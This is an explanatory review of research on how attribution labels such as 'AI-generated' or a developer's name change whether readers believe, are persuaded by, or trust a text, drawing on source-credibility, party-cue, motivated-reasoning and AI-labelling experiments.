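# How naming the developer of an AI output changes whether people accept it

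## What an attribution label is and how its effect is measured

An attribution label is a visible statement of who or what produced a text, such as a newspaper byline, the line "AI-generated" under a post, or the name of a chatbot at the top of its window. These labels matter more as AI systems write more of what people read. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2023 bills in the US Congress with a similar aim.

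A label is one kind of source cue, meaning any information about where a message came from that people use to judge it. Logos and recognisable writing styles can also be source cues. For AI text, the cue often identifies the developer, the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The basic experiment keeps the text the same and changes only the label, so any difference in readers' judgements is due to the label.

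### One text, five labels

In a hypothetical example, five groups of readers see the same short fact-check, each group under a different label. The fact-check reads, "The claim is partly true. The new law does raise the fee, but most households will not have to pay it."

- "Written by a policy expert." A trained person stands behind the words and could lose a reputation over them.
- "Generated by an AI model." The person disappears, and readers fall back on whatever they think of machines in general.
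- "Generated by Grok." Some readers have used this chatbot and many more have read about it, so a track record comes along with the name.
- "Generated by an AI model built by xAI." This is Grok's developer, and the name brings in owners and a public figure, Elon Musk, who founded the company. Some people who know the chatbot will learn only here who makes it.
- "Generated by a Chinese company's AI model." Readers get a country and, for many of them, a government, but no hint of which company or which model.

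A statement like "this model leans left" is a claim of bias, separate from the label, and can accompany any of the five. Real bias is in the text of the fact-check, whether or not the text carries a label.

Researchers sometimes combine the kind of author with other information in a single label. *The human-authorship halo*, a 2025 paper on how people and AI models judge literary style, first used the label "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", which mixes the kind of author with a brand. One replication used wording that favoured the AI, with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". A second used the neutral pair "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The original pattern held in both replications. Gallegos and colleagues addressed a related problem by describing both sources as experts. Their participants read a message from either an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy"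 or a "policy expert trained in U.S. policy".

Even a clean label can change beliefs about things it doesn't mention. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) used invented scenarios about foreign countries and found that calling a country "a democracy" also changed people's beliefs about where in the world it was. The paper calls two versions of a survey information equivalent if switching between them changes none of these background beliefs. The label "a Chinese company" very likely fails that test, since readers may also infer something about censorship or what happens to their data.

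How much it matters that readers infer other things from a label depends on the question. The measured effect, including those inferences, is the right measure of what happens when a regulator puts the label on a screen, but it doesn't show whether readers object to the nationality itself. Dafoe and colleagues recommend also asking participants about the background features, to see which beliefs changed. In their tests, specifying a background detail in the scenario helped, but only for that detail and others closely tied to it.

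### The stated author and the true author

The stated author of a text need not be the true one, so experiments can vary the two separately. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) did this in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, calling the true author the "source" and the stated author the "label". They used 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They told some participants that humans had written the advice, told others that an AI had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Because every combination of source and label occurs, the researchers can separate the effect of who wrote the advice from the effect of who participants believe wrote it.

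Many readers who see no label still form a belief about who wrote the text. GPT-4o wrote all the messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but in the group that saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The researchers still consider this group the right baseline for judging a labelling law, because most such proposals would leave human writing unlabelled.

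### What "acceptance" covers

Acceptance covers four separate outcomes: rating a text as credible, moving one's view towards the text's position, being willing to use the tool, and treating its result as legitimate. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to compare two boilers and find the comparison accurate, but still want the one she already preferred because her sister has it. She would use the chatbot again to ask about car insurance because it is quick. But if her housing association let the chatbot pick one boiler for the whole building, she would object because she would not accept its choice as binding.

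Studies that use more than one of these measures can show when the results differ. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with a policy before and after the message, and separately how accurate the message was and how likely they were to share it, all on scales from 0 to 100. They asked separately because earlier work had found that people's ratings of a political message poorly predict whether it persuades them. People's stated attitudes can also mislead. In Osborne and Bailey's *Me vs. the machine* (2025), people reported an aversion to AI advice and then rated it above human advice.

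*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and distinguishes it from reliance, which is acting on the advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, an experiment on financial advice, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) point out that people can report trust without following a recommendation, or follow one without much trust. They measured reliance by asking participants whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, so even this measure did not require anyone to risk money.

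Legitimacy is the measure least like a credibility score. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's acceptance of an outcome as fair even though they wanted a different one. To measure it, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, presented all 181 participants with decisions that went against their stated preferences, since ratings from people who liked the result would not have tested it.

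### The label effect as a subtraction

For any one of these outcomes, the label effect is a difference between two averages:

label effect = E[response | same text, label A] − E[response | same text, label B]

E stands for the average over the people in question, and the bar means "given". Suppose Republicans and Democrats rate the credibility of the fact-check about the fee from 0 to 100. Some see it attributed to "an AI model", others to "Grok". The numbers below are invented.

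| Invented ratings | "An AI model" | "Grok" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| Democrats | 58 | 45 | −13 |

The polarised response is the difference between the two parties' label effects, which here is 7 − (−13) = 20 points. With equal numbers from each party, the average effect would be −3, and a study that reported only that average would make the name seem hardly to matter. Comparing the two parties' ratings of the "Grok" version alone gives 17, which understates the response because Democrats had already rated the unnamed version 3 points higher. A study should report each party's effect alongside the gap, because effects of −2 and −22 would also differ by 20 points, even though the name would have lowered ratings in both parties.

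The choice of label B matters just as much. Suppose Republicans rate the fact-check 60 when it has no label (also an invented number). Labeling it "an AI model" then lowers the rating by 5 points, and changing the label to "Grok" raises it by 7. A researcher who compared "Grok" directly with no label would report a 2-point increase and could not tell that two larger effects had nearly cancelled.

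Political scientists have long used the same subtraction to measure the effect of a politician's name. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers, gives the example of a 2008 study in which voters judged an immigration proposal backed by Barack Obama, backed by John McCain, or with no backer named. Among Democrats, the difference between the Obama version and the version with no backer is the in-party effect, because Obama belongs to the party they support. The same comparison for McCain gives the out-party effect. The comparison is less clear for chatbots, since people first have to know or guess which side the developer is on.

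### Telling an effect from noise

With random assignment, a computer picks by chance which label each participant sees, so the groups differ only in the label, apart from small chance differences. Researchers cannot randomly assign political party. A polarised response therefore shows that the label affects Republicans and Democrats differently, but part of the reason may be age, schooling or how often each group uses chatbots.

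Researchers who preregister a study file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, which stops them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. To compare studies that use different scales, they often divide a difference in averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. The result is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the invented ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the Republican effect would be d = 0.28 and the Democratic one d = −0.52.

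A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a label has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest effect worth caring about, say 3 points either way, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction (Lakens, *Equivalence Tests*, 2017). To have an 80% chance of ruling out effects beyond d = 0.2, a study needs 429 participants under each label, and for d = 0.1 it needs 1,713.

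A manipulation check is a question used to find out whether participants noticed and believed the label. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) shows how important this check can be. In the study, 148 people, most of them beginners or close to it, took an online tutorial in writing small programs that draw pictures, and received comments on their code at four points. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the comments from a single prompt template, so their style was constant although the wording varied with each person's code. Two groups received comments labeled as AI, one after five seconds and the other after sixty. A third group of 50 people also waited sixty seconds but were told that the comments came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 of them (46%) did not believe it.

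The 27 who believed the human label, or were unsure, spent about 28% longer on the tasks than people who had waited just as long for comments under the AI label (d = 0.61). That difference missed the stricter threshold the researchers had registered because they were testing five behaviours. The disbelievers did worse than people who knew they were dealing with an AI, and wrote shorter and simpler programs (d = 0.77 for complexity). Believers and the AI groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they rated the comments, so measuring only opinions would have missed the difference in effort.

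The 28% differs from the label effect as the formula defines it, because the main analysis left out the 23 disbelievers, so random assignment alone no longer determined who was compared. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove that this practice can bias a result even when equal shares fail under each label, because different kinds of people may be failing. They advise keeping everyone in, or using only checks that come before the label. Morris and Maes found no significant difference between believers and disbelievers in age, coding experience or attitudes to AI, which is reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in traits that weren't measured. Morris and Maes also report that when all 50 people are counted, the average for the human label falls to the level of the AI groups or below it.

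It is common for some participants to misremember the label. In their first experiment, Festor and colleagues removed 288 of 931 participants who misremembered what they had read about the author. That left 268 people under the AI label, 218 under the human label and 155 with no label, which suggests that the check did not remove people evenly. Gallegos and colleagues ran their analysis both with all 1,601 participants who had passed an attention check and with the 1,515 who remained after the manipulation check, which seems the better practice.

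### Why rival products cannot simply be compared

Comparing ratings of a real ChatGPT answer and a real Grok answer, each under its own name, doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the answers will also differ in length, tone, choice of facts and perhaps political lean. A Democrat who marks down the Grok answer may be reacting to its content and might have done the same with no name on it. Response speed can also affect the results. Among the people in the coding tutorial who saw the AI label, those who waited sixty seconds wrote more complex programs than those who waited five (d = 0.55). In a study that compared instant AI comments with slow human ones, the delay would have made the human label look more effective.

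Using identical text under every label also has a drawback, because it removes the style by which people normally recognise a source. To try to avoid this, Kapadia and colleagues kept the facts, figures and recommendation of each piece of financial advice the same but wrote it in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum. They then showed each version with the right label, a wrong one or none. A similar study of chatbots would show Grok's answer and ChatGPT's answer each under both names. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the name, at least among participants who do not notice the swap.

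An effect measured in a survey may differ from the effect in the field. EGAP cites work by Boas and colleagues, who gave voters information about corrupt incumbents in a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting, and found very different effects on support.

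## Why a name can change the judgement of the same words

Psychologists were changing the names on texts to see how readers responded decades before AI models could write. Most of their experiments found that the name matters, but psychologists explain the effect in different ways. Some think a name changes how much of a message people believe. Others think it changes what people take the message to mean, or how hard they look for faults in it. Readers may also just be sensible about whom to trust. Anyone trying to correct a label effect needs to know which explanation applies. A good track record should persuade people who doubt a source's accuracy, but it may have no effect on people who are defending their side.

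### Trusted and distrusted sources

The classic experiment on source credibility took place in a Yale history class. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students a booklet of four short articles on current questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, with a name after each article. Some students read the submarine article attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Others read the same words attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The students gave their opinions on the four topics in that survey, straight after reading, and four weeks later. Attendance was optional and only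 61 students turned up all three times, which left 244 readings to analyse.

Hovland and Weiss counted the readings after which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those after which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% of readings for trusted names and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Yet the students learned the facts about equally well from both, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers on a four-question quiz. So they took in the argument under a distrusted name but accepted it less often.

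The effect of the name varied by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer's name moved a net 36% of readers and *Pravda*'s a net 0%, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%). With about 30 readers for each name on each topic, a gap that small could easily be chance. Because no group read the articles without a name, Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made the article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s had made it less so, though they suspected mostly the second.

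Four weeks later the gap had gone. The effect of trusted names had fallen 10.7 points to about 12%, and that of distrusted names had risen 7.4 points to about 14%. Psychologists call the rise for distrusted names the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that people hold on to the content of a message longer than their reason for rejecting it. This can happen even if people remember the source, as long as its name stops coming to mind with the argument. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% could a month later.

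If this explanation is right, the name's influence should not fade when people are reminded of the name as they give their opinion. Hovland and Weiss were running an experiment to test this. They also doubted that fading would occur where a source is so closely tied to its position that thinking of the issue brings the source to mind. Both conditions make fading less likely for a chatbot, because its name appears at the top of the window every time someone uses it.

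### Taking the party's word

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand on an issue. It can sway people even if the party had no hand in writing the text. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) tested whether party cues or a policy's content had more influence on people's judgement. In the study, 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, offered almost none of the extras and ended permanently after 18 months. The first was at least as generous as any real programme at the time, and the second was at least as harsh.

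Half the students read that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan. The other half read the reverse. Both groups then rated their own support for the plan from 1 to 7.

| Average support for the plan (1–7) | Democrats back it | Republicans back it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, harsh plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
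| Conservatives, harsh plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported whichever plan the Democrats supported, and conservatives did the same with the Republicans. Whether the plan was generous or harsh did not reliably affect which group liked it. The students could tell the plans apart, though. In a second study, liberals who saw no party information preferred the generous plan (4.75 against 3.31). When Cohen told others that Democrats backed the harsh plan or that Republicans backed the generous one, the preference reversed (5.00 for the harsh plan against 3.20 for the generous one). Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare reversed their preference as readily as the others.

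Knowing their party's position can change people's judgement of a plan even when they seem to read it just as closely. Cohen's third study gave conservatives both plans side by side, with or without the parties' positions. Those who saw the positions reported reading just as closely and remembered about as many details (9.82 against 10.14), but their preference reversed in the same way. In the fourth study, Cohen traced the effect to what people assumed about the plan. The party's backing changed what they thought the plan would do in practice and which moral values they saw in it. If that's right, a name can change what people take a text to mean as well as whether they believe it.

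The students did not notice this. In the first study they rated the details of the plan (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) as the main influences on their view, and rated the beliefs of "the typical Democrat or Republican" at 3.25. Cohen suspected that some might be embarrassed to admit following a party, so in a further test participants sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes. They still reported no more party influence when there had been some than when there had been none.

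These studies were small, with about nine students behind each number in the table, and Cohen had picked the participants for their strong views. More recently, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference, which fits Cohen's finding that people who read closely also followed their party.

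### Marking down an opponent's offer

In Cohen's first study, when one party backed a plan, the other opposed it, so liking one's own side and disliking the other pushed people's judgements in the same direction. Negotiation researchers have studied the effect of disliking the other side separately. They call it reactive devaluation when people rate a proposal lower because an opponent made it.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real peace plans to test whether people judge a plan differently depending on who they think wrote it. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli government plan less favourably when they believed it came from the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

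The second study also showed that people can treat their own government as "the other side". Israel had a dovish government at the time of the plans, meaning one inclined to compromise. Jewish participants with hawkish views judged a proposal attributed to that government to be relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Arab participants did too, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks seem to have given more weight to the government's politics than to its nationality.

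A third study looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who offers it, as Cohen's students had with the welfare plan. A phrase about security arrangements can be read as a safeguard or a loophole, and a reader who knows an adversary drafted it has reason to look for the loophole.

### Seeing hostility in even-handed coverage

A name can change how people judge a text, but people also infer from a text who must have produced it. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news, with the same labels, about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Only the viewers differed: 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

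Students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9, pro-Arab students 6.7 and neutral students 3.8. Each side also thought the editors' personal views were opposed to its own.

Vallone and colleagues argued that two separate processes were involved. First, people apply different standards. Someone who is sure that the truth lies almost entirely on one side will find a balanced report unfair, even if they agree with everyone else about what was in it. Second, the two groups perceived the same programmes differently. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, whereas pro-Israeli students recalled 16% and 57%. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for these differences in recalled content, so both processes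 seem to contribute.

Within each camp, the students who rated their own knowledge highest saw the most bias against their side. The researchers' explanation is that informed people can think of more facts that a fair programme would have included. But they couldn't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of passion, because the students who said they knew most were also the most involved.

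The effect is not universal either. After the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers showed newspaper and magazine articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants cared much about the candidates, and the election was over. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the election, two-thirds called the media fair, but 89% of those who saw a bias thought it worked against their own candidate.

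This matters for claims of bias about AI models, because committed readers could see a slant in a model's answers even if the text were balanced and named no developer. Vallone and colleagues similarly expected that even the most impartial mediators, such as referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators, would face accusations of bias.

### Motivated scepticism

Motivated reasoning is judging evidence in a way that protects a conclusion or group loyalty one already holds. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports the best-known political experiments on it. The paper starts from the idea that people feel something about a name like Hillary Clinton before they consciously recall who she is, and that this feeling steers their reasoning. On this view, people try to be fair and usually believe that they have been.

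Taber and Lodge ran two nearly identical experiments, with 126 and 136 political science students, on gun control and affirmative action. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and be objective. In one task the students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against, all taken from real interest groups and matched for length and complexity. Students rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. This bias was largest in students with strong opinions or more political knowledge, while those with weak opinions or little knowledge showed little or no bias.

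The computer also timed their reading. Overall, students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25–50% more. To find out what they were doing with the extra time, Taber and Lodge asked the second group to write down their thoughts. These students wrote many more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with, nearly all of them critical, and mostly let arguments they agreed with pass without much scrutiny.

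In another task, the students faced a grid of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the name of the group behind it, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. They could open eight, and were told to look at both sides so that they could explain the issue to others. Politically knowledgeable students chose groups on their own side 70–75% of the time. The names affected them before they had read any argument, by influencing which ones they opened. Experiments that have everyone read and rate a text can't measure this effect, because participants don't choose what to read.

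Taber and Lodge tested whether reading both sides of an issue moved students closer together or further apart. They fitted a line that predicts each student's attitude after the task from their attitude before it. A slope of 1 means that differences between students stayed the same size, and a slope above 1 means that they grew. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated the affirmative action arguments, the slope was 1.27. Students who had been lopsided in their ratings or their choice of sources moved apart, and students who had been even-handed did not. This is what we would expect if biased handling of evidence causes polarisation, but the researchers couldn't assign anyone to be biased, and lopsided students may have differed in other ways.

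### Discounting as sound inference

These reactions may not all be failings of judgement. Taber and Lodge were unsure whether to call their students biased. They thought one could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout and describe the same students as reasonable people who give weight to views they have thought about and are wary of strategic opponents. Druckman and McGrath (2019) go further in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*. A person who wants only the right answer will still reject a message if they doubt its source, so the rejection alone doesn't show that they want to protect anything.

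Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes the argument exact. When a source declares a claim true,

new odds that the claim is true = old odds × P(source says "true" | claim is true) ÷ P(source says "true" | claim is false)

P stands for probability, and the bar again means "given". The second part, one probability divided by the other, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the source's statement counts as evidence.

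Suppose two readers think a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so their odds are 1 to 1, and a fact-checker then says it is true. The first reader believes this fact-checker says "true" of 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The verdict therefore multiplies that reader's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, which raises their belief from 50% to 82%. The second reader agrees about the true claims but thinks the fact-checker also says "true" of 70% of false ones. For this reader, the verdict multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, and belief rises to 56%. The readers end up 26 points apart after seeing the same verdict, though neither reasoned incorrectly. If they belonged to opposing parties, an experimenter would record a polarised response.

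The same rule can make a name count against a text. Suppose a negotiator thinks an adversary would propose 80% of the possible plans that would hurt the negotiator's side and 40% of those that would help it. The ratio for a helpful plan is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so if the negotiator first gave a plan a 50% chance of helping, learning that the adversary wrote it lowers that chance to 33%. Reactive devaluation can therefore occur without any bias. A paper on Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), similarly argues that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is reasonable evidence.

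In a side finding, Cohen's liberal and conservative students both rated a plan more highly when it ran against the reputation of the party backing it. A generous plan with Republican backing, for example, averaged 4.94, against 3.70 for a harsh plan with the same backing. If Republicans would back almost any harsh plan, their support for one is weak evidence that it is good, but their support for a generous plan suggests that it has unusual merit. Cohen's several possible explanations included that people trust those who speak against their own leanings.

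It can even be correct to think worse of a source because it disagrees with you. Suppose readers think a fact-checker is equally likely to be careful, saying "true" of 20% of false claims, or careless, saying it of 70%. Either kind says "true" of 90% of true claims. The fact-checker now says "true" of a claim that one reader thought only 10% likely. For this reader, the probability of that verdict is 0.27 from a careful fact-checker and 0.72 from a careless one, so the chance that the fact-checker is careful drops from 50% to 27%. For a reader who thought the claim 90% likely, it drops only to 49%.

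But the reader who started at 10% and now doubts the fact-checker should still move up, to 18%, because the average ratio over the two kinds of fact-checker is 2, which doubles the odds. The other reader's odds also double, taking them from 90% to 95%. An equally good verdict in the opposite direction, from a source they trust equally, would halve the odds and put both readers back where they started. So different opinions about the claim can't by themselves explain why Taber and Lodge's students drifted apart after reading balanced arguments. Perfect reasoners would have needed to trust different sources from the start, as the students may well have done on gun control.

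### How to tell the two readings apart

The most direct way to test for bias is to ask people, before they see any label, how often they think the source is right about true claims and about false ones. The researcher can put those two numbers into Bayes' rule and compare the result with how people's beliefs actually change. Someone who answers 90% and 70% should believe a claim more when the source says "true", so if their belief falls, they are not following their own stated view of the source. However, loyalty may also have shaped that stated view, and the method would miss this bias.

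Randomising the source's track record avoids some of that problem. Researchers could show Republicans and Democrats a source's past verdicts and how each turned out, and vary how good the record is. Readers who care about accuracy should trust a source more after a good record, whichever party they associate it with. If readers reward a good record only when the source is on their side, the explanation that they are reasoning soundly becomes less plausible.

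A third option is to pay people for correct answers. If the label effect shrinks, part of it was probably people showing support for a side rather than saying what they believed. This works only for questions with a known answer, such as whether a law raised a fee, and not for questions like whether a welfare plan is a good idea.

Most label experiments cannot separate motivated reasoning from sound inference about accuracy. They assign a name at random, collect a rating, and find that people mark down the name they dislike, which is what both explanations predict. Random assignment does not help, because the name also changes beliefs about accuracy, and in politics people usually think the sources they dislike are wrong. Cohen's finding that people deny following their party leans a little towards motivated reasoning, since someone who knowingly treats the party as a good guide has no obvious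 reason to hide it. This is weak evidence, though, because people make plenty of sound inferences that they cannot report.

### When the name and the argument disagree

In practice, it may matter more whether a name stops people from considering the argument at all. Cohen's students seemed to give the content of the welfare plan no weight once they knew the parties' positions. A much larger experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, suggests otherwise. It collected about 22,500 answers from 4,531 American partisans on 24 real policy issues. Some participants read a persuasive message with arguments and evidence, some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and others got both or neither.

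The leaders' positions moved people, often by more than the arguments did. But an argument persuaded people about as much when their leader contradicted it as when they saw no leader's position. Participants treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of information and added them together.

Bayes' rule also combines independent evidence this way. If an argument has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a leader's opposition has one of 0.5, the argument alone raises a reader from 50% to 67%. The leader's opposition alone lowers the reader to 33%, and adding the argument brings them back to 50%, so the argument adds 17 points both times. This doesn't prove that the participants reasoned well, since they may have trusted their leader's judgement far more than it deserved. But it is evidence against the idea that loyalty makes partisans ignore the other side's case. With 24 issues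 and thousands of people, it is also much stronger evidence on this question than Cohen's study, which had a handful of students per condition, an invented plan and a cue from an almost unanimous party.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (August 2026) seems to show the opposite. In its experiment, US adults read accurate information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or the misinformation followed by a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced perceived harm only when it was attributed to leaders of the reader's own party, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

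The results may differ because the leaders played different roles in the two experiments. Tappin and his colleagues gave people arguments they could weigh for themselves, while the leader took the opposing side. In the vaccine experiment, the leaders were the source of the correction. Readers can't test a vaccine themselves and have to take much of a correction on trust, so if they doubt the speaker, they doubt everything the speaker says. If this explanation is right, a name should matter most on texts that give a verdict without a way to check it, such as the invented fact-check about the fee, which gives no source.

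## Labels that say only "AI" or "human"

The simplest attribution label, "AI-generated", identifies the author as an AI without naming the model, company or country. Researchers had reasons to expect it to make readers either more or less likely to accept a text. Governments have begun to require such labels, so it matters which effect they have.

### Two opposite predictions

People often trust an algorithm's output less than a person's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. It tends to appear when people have an algorithm's past errors in mind and when the task calls for judgement, according to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Writing about public policy takes a lot of judgement, so readers might rate an article on it lower if they learn that an AI wrote it.

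The opposite prediction comes from the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective and accurate. AI companies encourage this assumption when they advertise their models' expert reasoning and exam results. Gallegos and colleagues preregistered both predictions, testing whether a message labelled as AI would persuade people less than one labelled as human, and whether it would persuade them more than one with no label.

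People may have social reasons to prefer a machine in conversation. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to concede more easily to an AI, because conceding to another person means losing face. A chatbot also seems to belong to no party or group, at least until people link its developer to one.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the predictions differ over how often readers think an AI says "true" of a false claim.

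### A small penalty on headlines

Most early experiments supported the first prediction, though a few found no effect. Palmer and Spirling (2023) found that people judged political arguments less favourably if they believed an AI had written them. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reported two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain.

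In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw ChatGPT's version. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether or not the headline was true and whether or not ChatGPT had written it. Labeling a headline as false lowered them by 9.33 points, so readers did not take "AI" to mean "false". Readers who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

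To find out why, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment in which they told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished the wording, others that it had written a first draft, and a third group that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only in the third group and among people who got no explanation, so people who see the label alone seem to assume that no human supervised the text. That is a reasonable worry in news, and it suggests that the lower ratings are partly a reaction to the lack of human editing.

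These experiments measured ratings but not persuasion.

### Ratings of a text and changes of mind

Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion directly. They chose four proposals that Americans rarely discuss and are not divided over, so that people would be open to changing their minds. The proposals were geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), importing medicines, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content. In July 2024, each participant read a message in favour of one proposal, with the expert AI label, the policy expert label or no label. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand.

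The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most people believed the labels (94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human one). Yet the AI label made no significant difference to support, to ratings of the message's accuracy or to willingness to share it. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96).

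These intervals rule out a large effect but not a small one. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30% of the average persuasive effect, enough to matter to a campaign. The AI label probably reduced the message's effect by less than 2 points compared with no label, which is the baseline for judging a labelling law. When the researchers excluded the 86 people who disbelieved their label, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points and came close to significance. The label's effect varied by age but not by party. Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

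The word "expert" in the AI label may have offset some distrust of AI. That same summer, Wang and colleagues tested a plainer label on a random sample of 3,861 adults in Britain. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page made to look like BBC News. Half of them saw an "AI" icon at the end of the article, with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

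The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by 0.022 on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.09, so support almost certainly fell by less than perceived accuracy did.

This pattern would fit the idea that labels change how people rate a source or a text more than they change minds. But Wang and colleagues asked about support only after people had read the article, and they had no comparison group that read no article, so their study can't show whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no persuasion to reduce. Their null result on support is therefore weaker evidence than the one from Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages did change minds.

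Half of the British participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.160 points weaker among them, which implies a drop of roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 for the rest. At the time, only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT weekly. Much of the penalty may have come from unfamiliarity, in which case it should shrink as people get used to AI. Some of it may also be specific to ChatGPT, since the label named it.

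In a study of short fiction, the author label greatly changed readers' picture of the author but barely affected their opinion of the text. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Claude write two stories of about 200 words. They presented a story as the work of "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", as the work of an American short fiction writer called J. Taylor, or with no author named. Readers typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor, 75 when no author was named and 6 when it was credited to Claude.

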